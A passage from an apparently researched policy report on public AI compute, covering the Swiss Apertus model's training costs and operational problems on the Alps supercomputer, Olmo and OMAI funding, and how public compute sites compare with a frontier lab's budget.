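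Waiting times have the same weakness. NAIRR promises an answer to small requests in two weeks, and EuroHPC has promised similar speed for large ones. But researchers care about the total time from applying to getting a result, which includes the wait for an account, the transfer of data and the queue for each job. The size of the allocation matters too. An academic who can get a few GPUs locally within days has no reason to wait two weeks for four more, but would benefit from waiting that long for a hundred GPUs for a month.

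Even good usage figures would not show whether the research was worth paying for. Papers that use more computing power rank only slightly higher by citations, so a programme could run at full capacity and still have little effect on research. A fairer test would compare what applicants who narrowly won computing time and those who narrowly missed it had published, built or discovered a few years later. NAIRR could do this because it scores proposals and turns some down. NSF requires the operations centre to set measures of success and will review the centre's work after two years, in about September 2028.

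## What it would take for a public or pooled project to train a frontier model

Most public programmes divide their chips among many users. To train a frontier model, a programme would have to give one team a very large number of chips for months. Switzerland did this on a smaller scale in 2025 with Apertus, a language model that two universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, trained on a public machine.

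### Apertus

The Apertus project, run by EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists about 100 people who worked on the project, 17 of them in the core team.

The team trained both models on text in 1,811 languages, using 15 trillion tokens for the larger one. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. They excluded web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if an older crawl had already collected them. They published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, and scripts for rebuilding the data under a licence that allows commercial use.

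The machine was Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of these chips for roughly three months. Preparations had begun in 2024.

The technical report compares the finished assistant with other models of the time, and the table shows some of the scores, in per cent. OLMo 2 is also fully open, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 are open-weight models released nine to twelve months before Apertus.

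| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Common sense in many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

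Apertus did well on some multilingual tests and poorly on mathematics and programming. A lack of compute cannot explain the whole gap, because OLMo 2 did better in general knowledge and mathematics with less than half as many parameters. Unlike Apertus, most of the other models had been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Apertus team had also given up data that other developers use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, said that leaving out such data lowers a model's general ability (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

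An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American ones when it came out. *Apertus tested*, from heise online, also found that the model could not compete with the state of the art, but counted it among the most transparent available.

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and the project team knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, some of them too sensitive to send to a commercial provider. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not yet used it for clients, because too many of the answers went beyond the sources it was given.

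The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, with image and audio input and better reasoning. It is the same model trained further, with the larger size reaching a total of 17 trillion tokens, according to slides from SAMS (2026). The extra two trillion tokens added only about 13% to the original run's computation. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models.

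### What the Apertus run cost

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the size of the run:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The Apertus team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. By the simpler estimate, Apertus took 20 times as much computation as GPT-3 and more than twice as much as Marin's largest model, but Grok 4 took about 79 times as much as Apertus.

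An H100 at 35% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour:

(6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5 million H100-hours

At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, 5 million chip-hours would cost $7.5 million to $15 million. The actual run took about 6 million chip-hours, worth $9 million to $18 million, not counting time lost to failures and early performance problems.

The lost time matters. At the top speed the team reached, 723 tokens a second per chip, 4,096 chips would get through the text in 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues nevertheless think that a repeat would realistically take 90 days, even with everything already set up:

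4,096 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 8.8 million chip-hours

This brings the price to between $13 million and $27 million. Anyone planning a public model should therefore budget about 50% more than an estimate based on the chips' working speed.

### Olmo and its public funding

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a private nonprofit, but public money and computers have supported its Olmo models from the start. The institute used LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, for experiments on the first model, described in *OLMo* (2024).

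*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of what it took to train a later model. Ai2 reserved 1,024 H100s for the project, and 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The later stages of training used few chips but took a long time, because the team had to try many settings and the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which was lost to faults.

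Ai2 now has a much larger grant. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for OMAI, a project to build fully open models for science. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The project lasts five years, according to Peddie, in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*, so the budget averages:

$152 million ÷ 5 ≈ $30 million a year

At its planned 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend that annual sum on compute in a little over five hours. It is still a lot of money by academic standards. If all of it went on chip time, it would pay for 7 to 15 projects the size of Olmo 3 each year, but some of it has to pay for staff.

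Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that the first OMAI machines, which use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, began operating in May 2026. Ai2's newest language models, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November, are five small, fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers who want to study training on modest compute.

Ai2 had a difficult year. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down, and Lambert's Interconnects post mentions other prominent departures. Lambert thinks the cost of frontier-scale models has begun to push nonprofits out. Ai2's recent focus on science and research tools fits that view. In November, for example, Google gave it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

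### A large public site beside a frontier lab

Apertus and Olmo ran on thousands of chips. The largest public plans, such as the EU's gigafactories, involve about 100,000 chips per site. To compare such a site with a lab, one has to convert its chips into H100-equivalents. The 110,000 chips that Google is renting from SpaceX are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which gives a factor of roughly 2.5:

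one site: 100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100e

seven sites: 7 × 250,000 = 1.75 million H100e

Seven such sites would therefore have almost exactly the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. The public would control only part of this compute, because under the European plan governments would buy time equivalent to perhaps 430,000 to 540,000 H100e and private customers could take the rest.

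Even one site would be powerful by the standards of 2025. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, enough to repeat the Apertus run in about 20 hours or complete a run as large as Grok 4's in 67 days. A government that had such a site today and gave it to one capable team could plausibly train a model on the scale of the largest publicly estimated run.

But no government has one, and the labs will keep growing while it is under construction. The first European gigafactory could open in mid-2028, two and a half years after the date of the OpenAI estimate. If OpenAI's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it will then have:

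1.74 million × *g*^2.5

| OpenAI's yearly growth | OpenAI's compute in mid-2028 | One site compared with OpenAI | Seven sites compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 9.8 million H100e | 2.5% | 18% |
| Threefold | 27 million H100e | 0.9% | 6% |
| Fourfold | 56 million H100e | 0.4% | 3% |

The figure in the first row may be too low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and uses 12 gigawatts as an example. At 890 H100e per megawatt, 12 gigawatts would supply 10.7 million H100e, more than the first row gives for mid-2028. But a site that opens in 2028 would buy newer chips. If they were twice as fast as today's, the percentages in the last two columns would double. With either correction, a single site would still have far less compute than the lab.

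The training runs would grow too. If the largest run only doubled in size each year after Grok 4, it would take 4 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2028. One site would need almost a year and a half to complete it. Seven sites could do it in about eleven weeks if they worked as one machine, but they would be in different countries, with different owners and customers, and slow links between them. If runs grew fivefold a year, as they have on average since 2020, all seven together would need more than three years.

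OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while the EU hopes to raise €30 billion for its gigafactories over several years. The two sums are not directly comparable, because OpenAI mostly rents its compute while the gigafactories would own their equipment. Still, to keep up with OpenAI, a public project would have to raise about as much every year as the EU hopes to raise for the gigafactories in total.

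### What the final run leaves out

Suppose a government did find the chips for one run the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI priced at $490 million. It would first have to decide what to train, and the experiments that settle this usually cost more than the run itself:

total compute for research and development = cost of the final run ÷ its share of the total

If a $490 million run accounted for about 10% of the total cost, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be $4.9 billion. It would be $2.1 billion if the run accounted for 23%, the share Denain and Wu found at MiniMax, a follower that could copy some of the leaders' methods.

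Apertus shows how far a project can reduce the compute it uses for experiments. According to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS provided more than 10 million chip-hours for the language model and for other models in fields such as medicine. The main run took about 6 million of those hours. Even if all the rest had gone to Apertus experiments, the main run would have used more than half of the total. The team saved compute by testing its design on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the changes made training 30% to 40% more efficient. It could run so few experiments partly because others had published so much, but a project trying to get ahead of the labs would have nobody to copy.

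Small academic studies also use more compute than their final results suggest. The experiments in *LinMix* (2026), a paper on how to choose the mixture of training text, took about 34,000 GH200-hours. The whole project, including early attempts and failed jobs, took about 51,000, so about a third of the compute went to work that isn't in the paper.

At the frontier, engineers would cost less than chips but may be harder to get. Two hundred engineers at an assumed $1 million each would add $200 million a year. For a project the size of Apertus, salaries could easily exceed the price of the chips, though Apertus could draw on professors and doctoral students whom the universities already employed.

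Data is harder to price. A public body is under more pressure than a company to respect copyright and opt-outs, so it has to accept weaker results, as the Swiss did, or pay for licences. It would also need material for reinforcement learning.

Then people start using the model. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so inference overtakes the training run once users have gone through three times as many tokens as the model trained on:

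3 × 15 trillion = 45 trillion tokens

If a million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, Apertus would take about 12 years to reach that point. With 100 million people, it would take 45 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around a billion users, which is why half of OpenAI's compute goes to serving them. A public model that became popular would need a budget that grew with its audience, or companies willing to host it.

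The Swiss have chosen the second course for most users. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, while CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics. The Public AI Inference Utility, a separate project, serves people in other countries.

### Why shared machines suit long runs badly

Supercomputing centres usually divide a machine among hundreds of projects, whose jobs last hours or days. This keeps the chips busy, since a small job can fill almost any gap. A large training run needs thousands of chips at once for months, and if one fails, they generally all have to stop.

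The Apertus run could use up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 chips on Alps, or 38%. Other researchers had less of the machine during those months, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that people disagree about how the project's share was decided. Some of the centre's staff and chips went instead to teams competing for the Gordon Bell prize, an award for work on supercomputers. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses water from Lake Lugano.

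Projects that share a machine also slow one another down. Early in the run, the training speed fluctuated because unrelated jobs were using the same storage, until the engineers moved the data to faster drives. The training project disrupted other users too. Converting the text into tokens temporarily made the storage less available to them. When the team checked which websites had opted out, the flood of requests looked to internet providers like an attack, and a block on the centre's addresses would have cut off every other project.

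Coles and colleagues had to change much of how the centre worked. Jobs could now run for 48 hours and automatically queue the next job, and the engineers kept spare chips ready to replace broken ones. They saved the model every 250 steps because something failed every few hours. One bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing the machines. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version the centre had approved for Alps still contained it.

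Faults like these become much more common as a run grows. One program in the reinforcement learning software picked network ports at random, and two copies sometimes picked the same one. The chance of this was about 0.6% in small tests and 78% on 256 servers. Hardware faults also add up. If 4,096 chips fail once every three hours, and larger clusters have the same failure rate per chip, then 100,000 chips would fail about every seven minutes:

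3 hours × (4,096 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 7 minutes

The frontier labs have large teams working on such problems, and they can design a whole site around one kind of job. Alps had an advantage over most public machines because its software lets staff reassign servers between groups of users without rebuilding anything. Participants at EPFL's summit on open models said that many other centres have been slow to adopt even the standard software packages AI developers rely on.

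To train a frontier model, a public project would need its own site or guaranteed use of part of a larger one for a year or more. Buying computing time from a gigafactory and dividing it among thousands of small firms and researchers would not produce a frontier model, even if the total looked large enough.

### Matching the budget to the purpose

Three purposes come up most often in arguments for public compute, and their costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The table gives rough yearly compute costs, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour except where the estimate is based on a project's own budget.

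| Purpose | Example of a year's work | Rough cost a year | Main obstacle apart from money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and research | 100 studies the size of *LinMix* | $8 million to $15 million | Access to the labs' models |
| Fully open models some way behind the leaders | From a programme like OMAI to a cluster of 10,000 H100s | $30 million to $260 million | Data and engineers |
| Parity with the leaders | As much research compute as OpenAI | At least $25 billion, and rising | Staff, chips and time |

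A hundred independent testing studies of that size would take 5.1 million chip-hours, or about 580 chips running for a year. Several existing public machines are big enough for that. Access to the labs' models is harder to get than chips, so part of the budget should go to people who can negotiate access and run the tests.

**Fully open models.** The lower figure is OMAI's average yearly budget, including staff. It would cover one training run like Apertus's each year, plus experiments. The upper figure is the cost of renting one of the clusters the ATOM Project calls for. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly five times as many as Apertus took but a seventeenth as many as Grok 4 did. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year, they passed that size in late 2023. Because methods have improved, the model would be better than those of 2023, but it would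 not be near the frontier.

Whether that is good enough depends on the user. Lambert notes that researchers who study the inner workings of models are among the heaviest users of Olmo, and they need the training data more than the highest scores. Ticino's migration office needs reliable translation on its own machines. A ministry that wants a capable assistant would do better to download an open-weight model and adapt it, which costs far less than training one and leaves the ministry about half a year behind the labs. A fully open model is worth the extra cost when someone has to know what went into it, or wants to change the training and see what happens.

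If OpenAI again uses half of its compute for research in 2026, that half will cost $25 billion. A public lab could choose not to serve users, but it would still need roughly that much to run as many experiments as OpenAI, and more the next year. It would also start without the closed labs' staff, unpublished methods or income from customers. A lab with cheaper chips or better ideas might spend less, as some Chinese developers do, though they have stayed months behind the leading labs.

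The $25 billion is more than six times the 2027 budget that the White House requested for NSF. One per cent of it, $250 million, would rent the 10,000-chip cluster for most of a year even at the higher price.
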